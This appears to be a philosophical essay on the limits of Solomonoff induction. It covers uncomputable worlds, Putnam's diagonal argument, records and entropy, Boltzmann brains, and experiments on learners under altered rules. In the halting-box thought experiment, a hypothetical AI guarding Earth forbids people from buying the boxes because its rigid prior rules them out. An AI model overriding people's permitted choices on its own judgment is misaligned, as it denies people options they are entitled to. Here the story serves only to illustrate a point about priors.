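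Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that the regret bound for a Bayesian mixture also applies when the mixture includes every computable prediction method. Loss is measured in bits, so a credence of 1/2 in what happens gives a loss of one bit, and a credence of 1/4 gives a loss of two. For any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a method with weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits.

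Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising the best possible inductive inference. They compare Solomonoff's prior to the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics. They say any inductive question can be restated as a question about how a sequence continues. The prior keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, as Epicurus advised, and gives more weight to simpler ones, in line with Occam's razor.

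Sterkenburg distinguishes between a prior that is "universal" because it is reliable in every world and one that is "universal" because it does as well as any method anyone could use. The Solomonoff prior is reliable in every world only if all worlds are computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

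### The aliens and the halting box

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, challenges the claim of reliability with a story. An advanced alien civilisation tells Earth that some of the universe's physical laws are not computable. The aliens say they can make black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour. They hand over one free sample and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, provided nobody opens a box to see how it works. Earth's best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. Many people are ready to buy boxes for their families.

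An artificial intelligence in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its prior covers only computable worlds, so it assigns zero probability to such boxes existing. It concludes that the sample answered every question correctly by chance. Dai argues that this kind of prior does not capture what people mean by induction, because enough evidence could persuade people that uncomputable phenomena exist.

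The effect of correct answers depends on whether the prior is tiny or zero. Suppose a sceptic has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that the box works and assigns the remaining probability to its answering yes or no at random. Each correct answer is certain if the box works and has a probability of 1/2 if its answers are random, so each one doubles the odds that the box works.

| Correct answers | Odds that the box works | Sceptic's credence | Credence if the prior was 0 |
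|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0 |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 110 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0 |

At one question an hour, the sceptic goes from near-certain disbelief to near-certain belief in less than five days. The AI in the story never becomes more confident, because its odds start at zero and stay there when doubled.

In the discussion of an essay on the same theme, *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, one reader suggests another rival explanation, that the box might contain an enormous look-up table with the right answer for every program up to some huge size. Such a box is computable and would pass any test within its range. Another reader notes that aliens who had solved chess could prove it to us through a series of randomly chosen questions, without showing us the solution. No comparable protocol is known for the halting problem,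 perhaps because any check that people can carry out is a finite computation, and a longer finite computation could produce answers that pass it.

So no evidence can distinguish "the box is always right" from "the box is right about every program that anyone will ever test". Similarly, no evidence available today can distinguish "objects always fall" from "objects fall until noon tomorrow", but those two can be tested after noon. A person who gives both hypotheses about the box some credence will probably favour the first because it has no arbitrary limit, but a prior restricted to computable worlds rules it out from the start.

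### Why a stronger machine moves the problem up

Basing the prior on a more powerful class of machines, such as Turing machines that can consult a halting box, would not fix the problem. The argument that ruled out H also shows that these machines cannot solve their own halting problem. If the aliens returned with a box that solved it, the new prior would assign that box zero probability too. Dai points out that the same problem arises with any type of machine.

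He had earlier proposed skipping all the levels by measuring the length of descriptions in set theory instead of the length of programs. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n⁻ˡ to the weight of the object it describes. A halting box has a short description in set theory, so this prior gives a non-negligible probability to the first aliens having one. The prior fails for a device that can tell whether any given statement of set theory is true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it wasn't. The truth-telling device therefore has no description in set theory, so the prior assigns it zero probability.

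*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later essay, restates the argument for second-order logic, which can describe properties as well as things. One reader objected that the device is impossible, because someone could ask it whether it is about to answer "no". The reply was that the device only has to answer questions about the logic, which is a narrower subject than the universe containing the device. The reply is right, and it explains why there is always a next level up, since whoever defines a language can then imagine something that the language cannot describe.

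A second argument reaches the same conclusion without aliens. Berry's paradox concerns "the smallest integer not definable in under a hundred words", a phrase that seems to define that integer in under a hundred words. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, applies the idea to priors. For any prior P, let x be the first object in some standard list to which P gives a probability below an absurdly small number, such as 1 divided by a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. This description of x is short, so a prior that respects short descriptions should not treat x as so improbable. But P does, and every other prior has the same problem with its own x.

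Someone who accepts only programs as descriptions can object that "the first object to which P gives less than this" does not say how to compute x. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks in response how we can be sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone build a machine that finds x and shows it to us. The argument shows that no prior can give everything with a short description as much probability as that shortness warrants, because defining a prior creates new descriptions that mention it. It doesn't show that any of the possibilities given too little probability is at all likely.

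### Predicting well without believing

Yudkowsky, replying to Dai in 2009, gave up the claim that Solomonoff's prior is reliable and defended it as the best available method. In his view, the prior is meant to predict the universe as well as any computable method can, including the reasoning of a person who believes in uncomputable physics, and this does not assume that the universe itself is computable. If a person's method of trusting the box takes 300 bits to write as a program, then under the bound the prior will lose at most about 300 bits more than that person, whatever is inside the box.

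This changes what the AI in the story would do. Suppose it reads the box's answers and then watches engineers run the programs. "No program that the box labels endless will be seen to stop" is a computable prediction, and an AI with the Solomonoff prior would soon rely on it. It would often predict the answers too. If 412 of the first 1,000 programs stop, someone who knows only that number can run all 1,000 side by side until 412 have stopped, and then knows that the rest never will. A short program containing the numbers 1,000 and 412 can therefore print all 1,000 correct answers. For a million answers, the two numbers take about 50 bits. The AI would therefore lose only about 50 bits, plus a fixed overhead, in predicting all million answers, and would be unlikely to attribute the box's record to luck.

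*polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* replaces the box with something less compressible, a sheet of paper sold by the aliens that lists the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega. Omega is the probability that a computer will eventually stop when its program is generated by coin flips. No program much shorter than the list can print these digits. People verify a few digits at once and a few more over the next generations, and grow confident in the rest. According to the essay, the Solomonoff prior gives the next digit a 50% chance of being right, no matter how many earlier digits have been verified.

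That is a mistake if the AI has read the sheet. The digits are unpredictable when they first appear, but "each digit that anyone checks will match the sheet" is a simple rule about later observations. If this rule is 100 bits longer than the rule that treats each check as a coin flip, then 100 matches make the two rules equally credible, as they do for the human sceptic. The difference is that the human also believes that the digits nobody will ever check are correct. The AI's prior cannot represent that belief, because it assigns credence only to sequences of observations.

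A forecaster whose loss in bits is bounded can still lose an unbounded amount of money. *does solomonoff always win* considers a forecaster who uses the Solomonoff prior to bet a dollar on each bit, in a world that always produces the other one. The forecaster's credences approach 1/2 so quickly that it loses few bits compared with coin flipping, but it loses every bet, while either always betting on 0 or always betting on 1 would at least break even. Yudkowsky dismissed such hostile worlds as exceptional. The essay replies that calling them rare requires a prior over all worlds, including uncomputable ones, and that nobody has one.

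Dai also constructed a game without an adversary, using the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine can take before stopping, and it grows faster than any computable function. In each round a player can take a safe payment of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or gamble on a prize of 1, and the prizes are separated by gaps of BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on. A person who knows this always takes the safe payment after the first few rounds. A player with the Solomonoff prior gives rounds with simple descriptions, such as twice the last gap, a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of containing a prize, so it gambles on infinitely many of them and gets nothing. The example is valid, but each mistake forgoes only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the person does better because they already know the rule behind the gaps.

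A larger loss is possible if only the person can use the halting box. They could use it to predict every digit of omega perfectly, while the prior would lose one bit on each digit. This loss reflects the person's access to the box more than any fault in the prior, since an AI with access to the same box would have computable methods that use its answers.

### Treutlein's wager

In *A wager against Solomonoff induction*, Treutlein (2018) argues that an AI should give uncomputable universes some credence because they might contain more value than computable ones. He models a universe as a set of places where something valuable might exist. A computable universe has at most countably many such places, while an uncomputable universe might have uncountably many, which is a larger infinity. An AI that gave uncomputable universes no credence would ignore all of that value when choosing what to do.

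The wager requires only a positive credence in uncomputable universes, however small. This makes it hard to limit. Mathematicians have proved that there is no largest infinity, so for any universe the AI takes seriously, someone can describe another with more places in it. The wager matters only to an agent with goals about things it will never observe. Such an agent needs more than a prior that predicts observations well, because its beliefs about the unchecked digits or the true nature of the box could affect what it should do.

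### Simple for which machine

The formula for M refers to a particular universal computer, and a different computer gives a different prior. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program. If one computer needs a 200-bit program to imitate another, nothing takes over 200 bits more to describe on the first than on the second. Defenders call this the invariance theorem and take it to show that complexity is nearly objective.

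But 200 bits can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, enough to make a law that changes at noon tomorrow more credible than a constant one. Sterkenburg notes that for any sequence, a suitable choice of computers can make the difference in complexity arbitrarily large. He adds that for any two Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although in a computable world they are almost certain to converge.

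Choosing a Turing machine also favours worlds that change in discrete steps, as the machine does. A reader of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks how many bits such a machine needs to predict electric and magnetic fields, which vary continuously. Physicists in a world of continuous fields might reasonably think of a different machine as the simple one.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the prior's success at all. He has proved that replacing the fair coin flips with certain other computable random sources yields the same family of priors, even though a program's weight then no longer depends only on its length. The prior is guaranteed to succeed because it gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any given computable prior gives it. Any weights ensure this, as long as none is zero.

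### Whether physics decides what can be computed

Calling a world uncomputable assumes Turing's definition of computing. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Constructor Theory* (2012) that this definition reflects our physics. Different laws, he writes, "would in general make different functions computable", and therefore different mathematical statements provable. In an earlier passage, quoted in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, he says that people can build calculators and do mental arithmetic only because the laws of physics "happen to" allow physical models of addition and multiplication. *Hypercomputation* gives the example of a machine that can complete infinitely many steps, which could list every truth of arithmetic, something no Turing machine can do.

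*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that Deutsch overstates the role of physics. Physics determines which physical states can follow which, but mathematics determines whether a series of states counts as a computation and what it computes. This seems right, but it is compatible with most of Deutsch's point. The halting problem is beyond Turing machines in every possible world, because H leads to a contradiction in all of them. But people in the aliens' world can buy answers to it, so whether people can get answers depends on the world they live in.

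*Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics* argues that our reasons for trusting any computer's answers include logic and what we know about its physics. The buyers of a sealed box know nothing about its physics and must rely on its track record, so their confidence in its mathematics is inductive.

If Deutsch is right about what can be computed, the class of "all computable laws" is not a neutral starting point for a prior. People who grew up with halting boxes would treat a question to the box as a single simple step, and a law about which programs stop would seem no stranger to them than gravity does to us. Deutsch's *Constructor Theory* also warns against assuming that if a Turing machine could simulate a world's laws, something inside that world could compute them.

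### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even if the world is computable, no computable prior can learn every law it might have. Putnam proved this in 1963, as an objection to Carnap's attempt to design a formal inductive logic. For any computable method of prediction, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method assigns a probability of 1/2 or less, given the bits so far. Since the method is computable, so is the sequence. The method incurs a log loss of at least one bit on every round, while predictions from the program that generates the sequence would incur none.

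The resulting sequence can be very simple. For Laplace's rule, it can be the alternating pattern that the rule failed to learn from the emeralds. If the first bit is 0, the rule assigns a credence of 2/3 to another 0, so the next bit is 1. The credence then returns to 1/2, and the pattern can repeat.

The Solomonoff prior learns all computable sequences, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Defenders reply that a computer can approximate it. Running more programs for longer finds more that print x, so the estimate of M(x), the prior probability of x, rises towards its true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such values. Since both estimates are rising, their ratio can go up or down, and no one can tell at any stage how far it is from the correct credence. Sterkenburg adds that the user must stop somewhere to make a prediction. If a computable rule determines when to stop,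 the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

A stronger machine does not help either. A machine with a halting box could calculate the prior, but it could also generate a sequence that defeats any predictor equipped with the same box. Sterkenburg shows that this happens at every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the choice of computer behind the Solomonoff prior is arbitrary, and defenders reply that different versions of the prior almost surely converge as evidence comes in. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that people can use approximations. As Sterkenburg reports, Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot give both answers. An approximation that people can use is computable, so there is some computable sequence that it can never learn. Two approximations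 may be unable to learn different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will converge, even in a computable world. Defenders who rely on approximations therefore still have to justify their choice of computer, because the convergence reply applies only to a prior that nobody can use.

Defenders could agree on a set of approximations that all exclude the same computable laws and therefore converge. But they would then be ruling out those laws before seeing any evidence, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

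Sterkenburg thinks that the advice to approximate the prior gives almost no guidance. Every computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and time limit. The advice then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and the user still has to decide which kinds of law to favour. This is a strong objection to using the prior as a practical guide. The error bounds still hold, but they describe an ideal that no Turing machine can reach.

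The aliens' customers could use the box to approximate M(x). Whether the rising estimate of M(x) ever passes 1/2 is a question about whether a certain program stops, so the box can answer it. Each answer of this kind halves the range in which the true value can lie, and ten hours of questions would locate it to within about a thousandth. The customers could carry out Solomonoff's procedure to any accuracy they liked, but the procedure would assign zero probability to their own world.

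## What a world must be like to contain a reasoner

The aliens' customers could carry out Solomonoff's procedure because they had a box to query, time to query it, and somewhere to record the answers. Other worlds might lack even these. Conditionalisation is simple arithmetic, but whatever performs it must receive the evidence, keep its old credences until the evidence arrives, and then replace them.

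### Interaction, records and energy

A reasoner can learn about something only if the reasoner's state comes to depend on it. Bayes' theorem requires this under any physical laws. If someone were equally likely to seem to see a stone fall whether or not it fell, the likelihoods would be equal and the experience would not change their credence that it fell. Our laws determine how the dependence arises, for example through light, but no laws could let a reasoner learn about something unconnected to the reasoner.

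Records must also last until the reasoner uses them, though they need not be perfect. Suppose a one-bit record has a 10% chance of flipping each hour. The odds that it is correct are 9 to 1 after one hour, but only about 1.24 to 1 after ten. In a world where everything decayed this fast, a reasoner could learn from the last few hours but not from the distant past.

Under our laws, updating usually takes energy too. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. Our microscopic laws never merge two states, so the difference between them has to pass into the surroundings as heat.

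Conditionalisation erases information when new credences overwrite old ones. Credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in three hypotheses become 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when evidence rules out the third, but so do credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so nobody could recover the old credences from the new ones. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid erasure by recording every step, but a reasoner with finite memory eventually runs out of blank space. A machine that erased 10¹⁵ bits per second would need at least about three millionths of a watt, but a world that had reached the same temperature everywhere would have no usable energy to supply even that.

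Under other laws, erasing information might not release heat. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, a fixed rule turns the squares of a grid on or off according to their neighbours. Different patterns can lead to the same next pattern, so the rule erases information, and nothing in the grid corresponds to heat. Yet an isolated two-by-two block of "on" squares stays on forever, and programmers have built working computers from moving patterns.

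### Why records depend on the past

Our world's fundamental laws work almost the same way in both directions of time, but people have records only of the past. The usual explanation involves entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements would make a system look the same on a large scale. High-entropy states have vastly more arrangements, so systems tend to move towards them.

The same counting gives an absurd result about the past. Suppose a half-melted block of ice sits in a warm room, and every microscopic arrangement that fits its present appearance is equally likely. Then the ice will almost certainly melt further, but it was also almost certainly more melted ten minutes ago and has partly refrozen by chance. By the same reasoning, a photograph of a wedding probably formed by chance from disordered matter. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) explains that physicists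 usually avoid this result by adding a special initial condition to the laws, the Past Hypothesis, which states that the universe began with very low entropy. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) argues that this hypothesis is itself like a law.

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer explain records using the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a low-entropy state. To learn anything from a photograph, we must assume that the film was blank before the exposure. Checking that assumption would require another record, whose own "ready state" we would also have to assume, and so on. Albert and Loewer end this regress with the Past Hypothesis. According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), Albert thinks we can know about the past only if we assume this hypothesis.

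Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, find a gap in this explanation. It works for melting ice, whose entropy is rising, but much of what people know concerns systems whose entropy is not rising. Sunlight keeps the entropy of the weather roughly constant, yet we know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now. Wolpert and Kipper look at how a record gets into its blank state. Making blank film, or smoothing a beach so that it can take footprints, raises the entropy of the world as a whole. Entropy rises towards the future, so the blank state must lie in the past, and the record can only be about what has happened since then.

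A computer that knows a system's present state and its laws can work out the system's past or future without such a record. But a reasoner who does not yet know the laws has to start from records. If the system is chaotic, the computer also needs very precise data. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* notes that weather forecasts become unreliable after about a week, while people can keep weather records for millennia.

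| Requirement | What any world needs | What depends on our laws |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Some link between the reasoner and the thing learned about | Light and other physical signals |
| Records | Traces that last until the next update | The blank state of a record lies in the past because entropy rises |
| Energy | Nothing, as the Game of Life shows | At least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at room temperature |
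| Low-entropy past | Some reason to trust the records | A special beginning, because the laws alone do not favour one direction of time |

### Limits that hold under any laws

Even a world with ideal records and free energy could not contain a reasoner who was always right. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) proves this without assuming any particular laws. He represents an agent by two functions of the universe's whole history. X describes how the agent is set up, including the question it is considering, and Y is its yes-or-no answer. The agent can infer a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ might have, some setup guarantees that the answer is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ. This definition covers observation, prediction, memory and control.

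No agent can infer every quantity. For example, an agent cannot always infer its own answer, because no agent can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer 'no' to this question?"

Wolpert's other main theorem is that two agents cannot each infer the other's answers if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. For example, if we ask Bob whether Alice will answer "no", and ask Alice whether Bob will answer "yes", they cannot both be right. If Bob correctly says "yes", then Alice says "no", which is wrong. If Bob correctly says "no", then Alice says "yes", which is also wrong. This limit would hold even in a world with faster-than-light signals or a device that solves the halting problem.

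These theorems limit reliability but not coherence. Bob and Alice can each have coherent credences about the other's answer, even though at least one of their yes-or-no answers must be wrong.

### The survival argument

If a reasoner needs lasting records, then anyone who can ask whether nature is regular must have lived through some regularity. Yudkowsky remarked that if the future stopped resembling the past, he would mostly be dead, because his brain needs chemistry to work. He also argued that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with counter-inductive priors. Together these points explain why living reasoners find regularity in their past and expect more of it.

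A reasoner's survival so far doesn't show that nature will stay regular. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that nature is always regular, 0.2 that it is regular until noon tomorrow and chaotic afterwards, and 0.3 that it was never regular. Being alive today has a probability of 1 on the first two hypotheses and, we assume, 0 on the third. Updating on this evidence gives credences of 5/7, 2/7 and 0. Survival rules out the third hypothesis but leaves the odds between the first two unchanged at 5 to 2.

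The argument does support a practical conclusion. If chaos tomorrow would kill everyone, no plan made today could help against it, so a planner may as well prepare for a regular world. But this justifies only acting as if the world will stay regular, without raising one's credence that it will. The argument also does not apply to failures of regularity that people would survive. If carbon-14 began to decay at a different rate tomorrow, archaeologists would survive but would get dates wrong.

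### A deceived reasoner

The survival argument assumes that the past really happened. In 1983 the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen imagined someone whose experiences and apparent memories exactly match ours but come from a powerful demon. Nearly everything the victim believes about their surroundings is false, but they seem to reason as well as we do. Lehrer and Cohen asked whether the victim's beliefs are justified. This is called the new evil demon problem because Descartes had used a similar demon to ask whether anyone can be certain of anything.

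The demon case was an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, which Alvin Goldman had defended in 1979. Perception is unreliable in the demon's world, so a simple reliabilist has to call the victim's beliefs unjustified. Internalists hold that justification depends only on things like experiences and apparent memories, so they consider the victim exactly as justified as we are. Cohen strengthened the objection by adding a second victim who is just as unreliable but, unlike the first, reasons badly, believing whatever is comforting.

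Some reliabilists accept that the careful victim's beliefs are unjustified but say the victim is blameless. Others judge a process by how well it performs in our world or, as Goldman proposed in 1986, in "normal" worlds, which fit our general beliefs about our own. The careful victim then counts as justified, but the standard depends on our world or our beliefs about it, so people who lived where counter-induction worked could fail it even while predicting their own world perfectly.

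We can handle the case better by distinguishing rationality from reliability. The careful victim can be rational, staying coherent and conditionalising on every experience, while the wishful thinker is not, but neither has reliable beliefs about their surroundings. Norton's material theory counts the careful victim's inferences as unjustified too, because the facts that would support them are missing, so it cannot separate the two victims in this way.

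The victim's reliability also depends on what their beliefs are about. If the demon imitates a lawful world, the belief "I will see the next stone fall" will keep coming true, though there is no stone. The demon could do worse by altering the victim's memories between updates. The victim could then remain coherent at every moment but could no longer follow conditionalisation. Meta-induction has a defence against demons who spoil their own predictions, but that defence also needs an accurate track record.

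### Observers made by chance

Some theories in physics imply that most people with experiences like ours are mistaken about the world. In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium, and our part a rare random fluctuation into order. A fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS has a probability proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington concluded that a typical universe containing mathematical physicists would be as disorganised as their existence permitted. The smallest fluctuation that could produce such a physicist might be a single brain that has false memories and dissolves a moment later. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain.

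Eddington's point also limits the survival argument. An observer's existence requires order in one brain for a moment, but not billions of years of regular history or order in distant galaxies.

Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that a Boltzmann brain appears at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶), a number so small that the unit of time makes no difference. If the universe ended at about its present age, it would contain essentially none. But if it lasted e^(10¹²²) seconds and kept fluctuating, it would contain vastly more Boltzmann brains than the 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers he allows for. The leading cosmological model may describe such a universe, though Carroll thinks the details of quantum physics or a decay of empty space could prevent this outcome.

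Carroll argues that we cannot rule out being Boltzmann brains by checking that the world still looks orderly, because in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains, most observers who remember having just checked are also fluctuations. His own objection to theories that predict such a universe is that they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", a problem he calls cognitive instability. Someone who accepts such a theory because of astronomical data must conclude that their memory of the data, and of the physics used to interpret it, probably arose by chance. Carroll therefore gives these theories a prior of zero, or very close to it.

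*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) replies that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. Random fluctuations would seldom produce experiences as orderly as ours, so our experiences are strong evidence against theories on which most observers are fluctuations. This argument assumes that we are a random sample of all observers. Carroll criticises that assumption with an example from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that Jupiter's atmosphere contains a trillion intelligent creatures. If we are a random sample of the solar system's observers, the fact that we are human lowers the probability that the creatures exist to under 1%, without anyone looking at Jupiter. Carroll would compare us only with observers who have exactly our data, in which case we cannot use that data to tell whether we are fluctuations.

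Another response attacks the argument for Boltzmann brains, which starts from present data and the laws of physics. Laws relate events at different times, so present data support them only if some of the data are reliable records of earlier experiments. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) points out that reliable records require entropy to have risen up to the present, whereas under the Boltzmann brain hypothesis it has been falling. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, develop this point and conclude that the argument is circular. They stress that this defeats one argument for the hypothesis but does not show that the hypothesis is false.

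Wolpert and colleagues find the same weakness in the Past Hypothesis. Boltzmann's mathematics describes how entropy varies but does not specify the times at which to treat its value as known. If we use only today's value, entropy was probably higher yesterday, as the Boltzmann brain hypothesis implies, but if we use only the low value at the Big Bang, entropy has probably been rising ever since. A Bayesian should use all the data considered reliable, which includes both values. They note that even using both can imply, for some values, that entropy was falling in the very recent past. Trust in records therefore has to come from the prior, as trust in induction does.

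*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the Boltzmann brain problem as a kind of no-free-lunch theorem, which makes its connection with induction explicit. Even in a universe without any Boltzmann brains, a reasoner with no inductive bias would have to conclude that they were probably one. They would consider all arrangements of matter that fit the present evidence equally credible, and hardly any of those arrangements have an orderly past. This prior gives the reasoner no grounds for trusting memory, just as a prior that treats all sequences as equally likely gives no grounds for prediction. Carroll responds to the problem by rejecting certain cosmologies in advance, but a prior that favours orderly histories would protect our trust in records whichever cosmology is correct.

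### Induction before physics

The physicist Markus Müller goes further and treats induction as more fundamental than physical law. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (Müller 2017) assumes no external world. It postulates that an observer is always in some state that a string of bits can describe, and that the Solomonoff prior, given the states so far, determines the probability of each possible next state, where this probability is a chance rather than a credence.

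Müller then proves that regularities tend to last. His result covers any yes-or-no test of an observer's experiences that a computer can run and whose future results are open. If the answer has been "yes" n times in a row, the chance of another "yes" is greater than 1 − 1/n, for all but finitely many n. He compares picking up a regularity to catching a cold, since both may begin by accident but then persist.

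A further theorem explains why observers might seem to live in a world with simple laws. Suppose the shortest program that generates a world's chances for an observer's experiences is K bits long. Then the probability that the observer's actual chances approach those of that world is at least 2⁻ᴷ. This minimum is about a million times greater for a 50-bit program than for a 70-bit one. In *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller 2024), the program plays the role of an external world, which starts in a simple state and develops by simple rules, much as ours did after the Big Bang. Müller does not know whether every observer's chances must approach those of some such world.

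Observers can also come to share a world. If Abby's friend Bambi keeps having experiences in Abby's world, Bambi's own chance of seeing the sun rise approaches her chance of seeing it in Abby's world.

On this theory, the number of Boltzmann brains does not affect what anyone should expect. A person who remembers an ordinary life should expect more of the same because, given that life, an ordinary next moment is easier to compress than a sudden burst of heat.

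McQueen and Müller (2026) debate the proposal in *Realism about the external world*. Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external world, asks what the chances are chances of. He argues that if there are observers in addition to the states, it should be possible to count them, but Müller's solution to the Boltzmann brain problem rules out counting them. If there are only abstract states, nothing seems to make successive states belong to the same person. Müller replies that physicists also use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean, but he concedes that this part of the theory needs more work.

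McQueen's other objection concerns information that an observer has without being aware of it. An insect near the edge of a table may have signs of the edge in its nervous system, which make a fall predictable even though the insect doesn't expect one. A Boltzmann brain might likewise contain signs of the hot gas around it, which would make its disintegration likely on Müller's own theory. Müller answers that the vast majority of such brains would be almost uncorrelated with their surroundings, because the brains and their surroundings arose from independent random motions. This is a good answer for typical fluctuations, but McQueen and Müller both accept that the theory still has to explain how people should form expectations when they know only part of their own state.

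The version of Müller's theory with the strongest theorems assumes that observers never forget anything, an assumption he is trying to remove. A deeper limitation is that the theory assumes the past is a guide to the future, which is what Hume wanted someone to justify. Another theory could instead take its probabilities from the prior that treats all sequences as equally likely. Müller can say that his postulate explains why we find simple laws, whereas ordinary physics takes them for granted. But his theorems imply that in the long run his predictions match those of any physics that a computer can simulate, so ordinary experiments cannot decide between them. Their predictions differ only in cases such as whether a dying person will wake up in a computer simulation, where nobody else could check the answer.

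## Experiments on learners under altered rules

Researchers can change the rules of a game or simulation and measure how quickly people and AI systems adapt, though they cannot move an observer into another universe.

### People in altered video games

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, takes a key and reaches a door. They also made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same underlying structure. They recruited 120 new players for each version and asked them to finish as fast as they could, without telling them the goal.

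| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Screen turned so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as enemies that look like coins | 6.1 |
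| Textured space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues masked at once | 20 |

Sideways gravity added about a minute to players' time, far less than most of the visual changes did. It was a mild change, though, because gravity worked the same way in a new direction and players could undo it by tilting their heads. With all the visual cues masked, people took 20 minutes, eleven times as long as in the original game, although things still fell downwards. That figure probably understates the difficulty, since many people gave up on that version and the researchers had to raise the pay.

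Misleading objects slowed people down more than plain blocks did. In Bayesian terms, players who see a plain block spread their credence over what it might do, while players who see a coin are confident that it is safe to touch. They then need evidence to overcome that confidence, which they get here when their character dies.

In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, needed about 4 million in both cases. Even with uninformative pictures, the program needed about 600 times as many actions as people did, because most of what people expected of a game was still true. The program also had a built-in assumption, since its network processes similar-looking parts of the screen in the same way, and it took nearly twice as long to learn when similar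 things no longer looked similar.

Strong expectations can also lead players to miss rewards. Thirty people played a game that showed a robot and a princess. They went straight to the princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### AI systems that search for altered laws

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that includes physics textbooks, so a correct answer about gravity may come from memory. To test inference instead, researchers invent laws that no textbook contains.

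Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered known laws from 12 areas of physics to make the 324 tasks in *NewtonBench*. For example, gravity might weaken with distance as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². A language model chooses masses and distances, receives the resulting forces, and must submit the exact formula. Doubling the distance divides the force by 4 under Newton's law but by 2.83 under the altered one, so clean measurements quickly rule out Newton's law. Of the 11 models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 75.9% of its formulas correct overall and 40.3% in the hardest setting. Even very slight measurement noise lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, by 12 to 16%.

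A year later, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three lighter models on the same kind of task, and they found between 38% and 67% of the laws. The researchers then had each model keep a written record of its hypotheses, its credence in each, and the evidence for and against them. Success rose to between 53% and 72%. The share of runs in which one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis fell from 15.7% to 9.5%.

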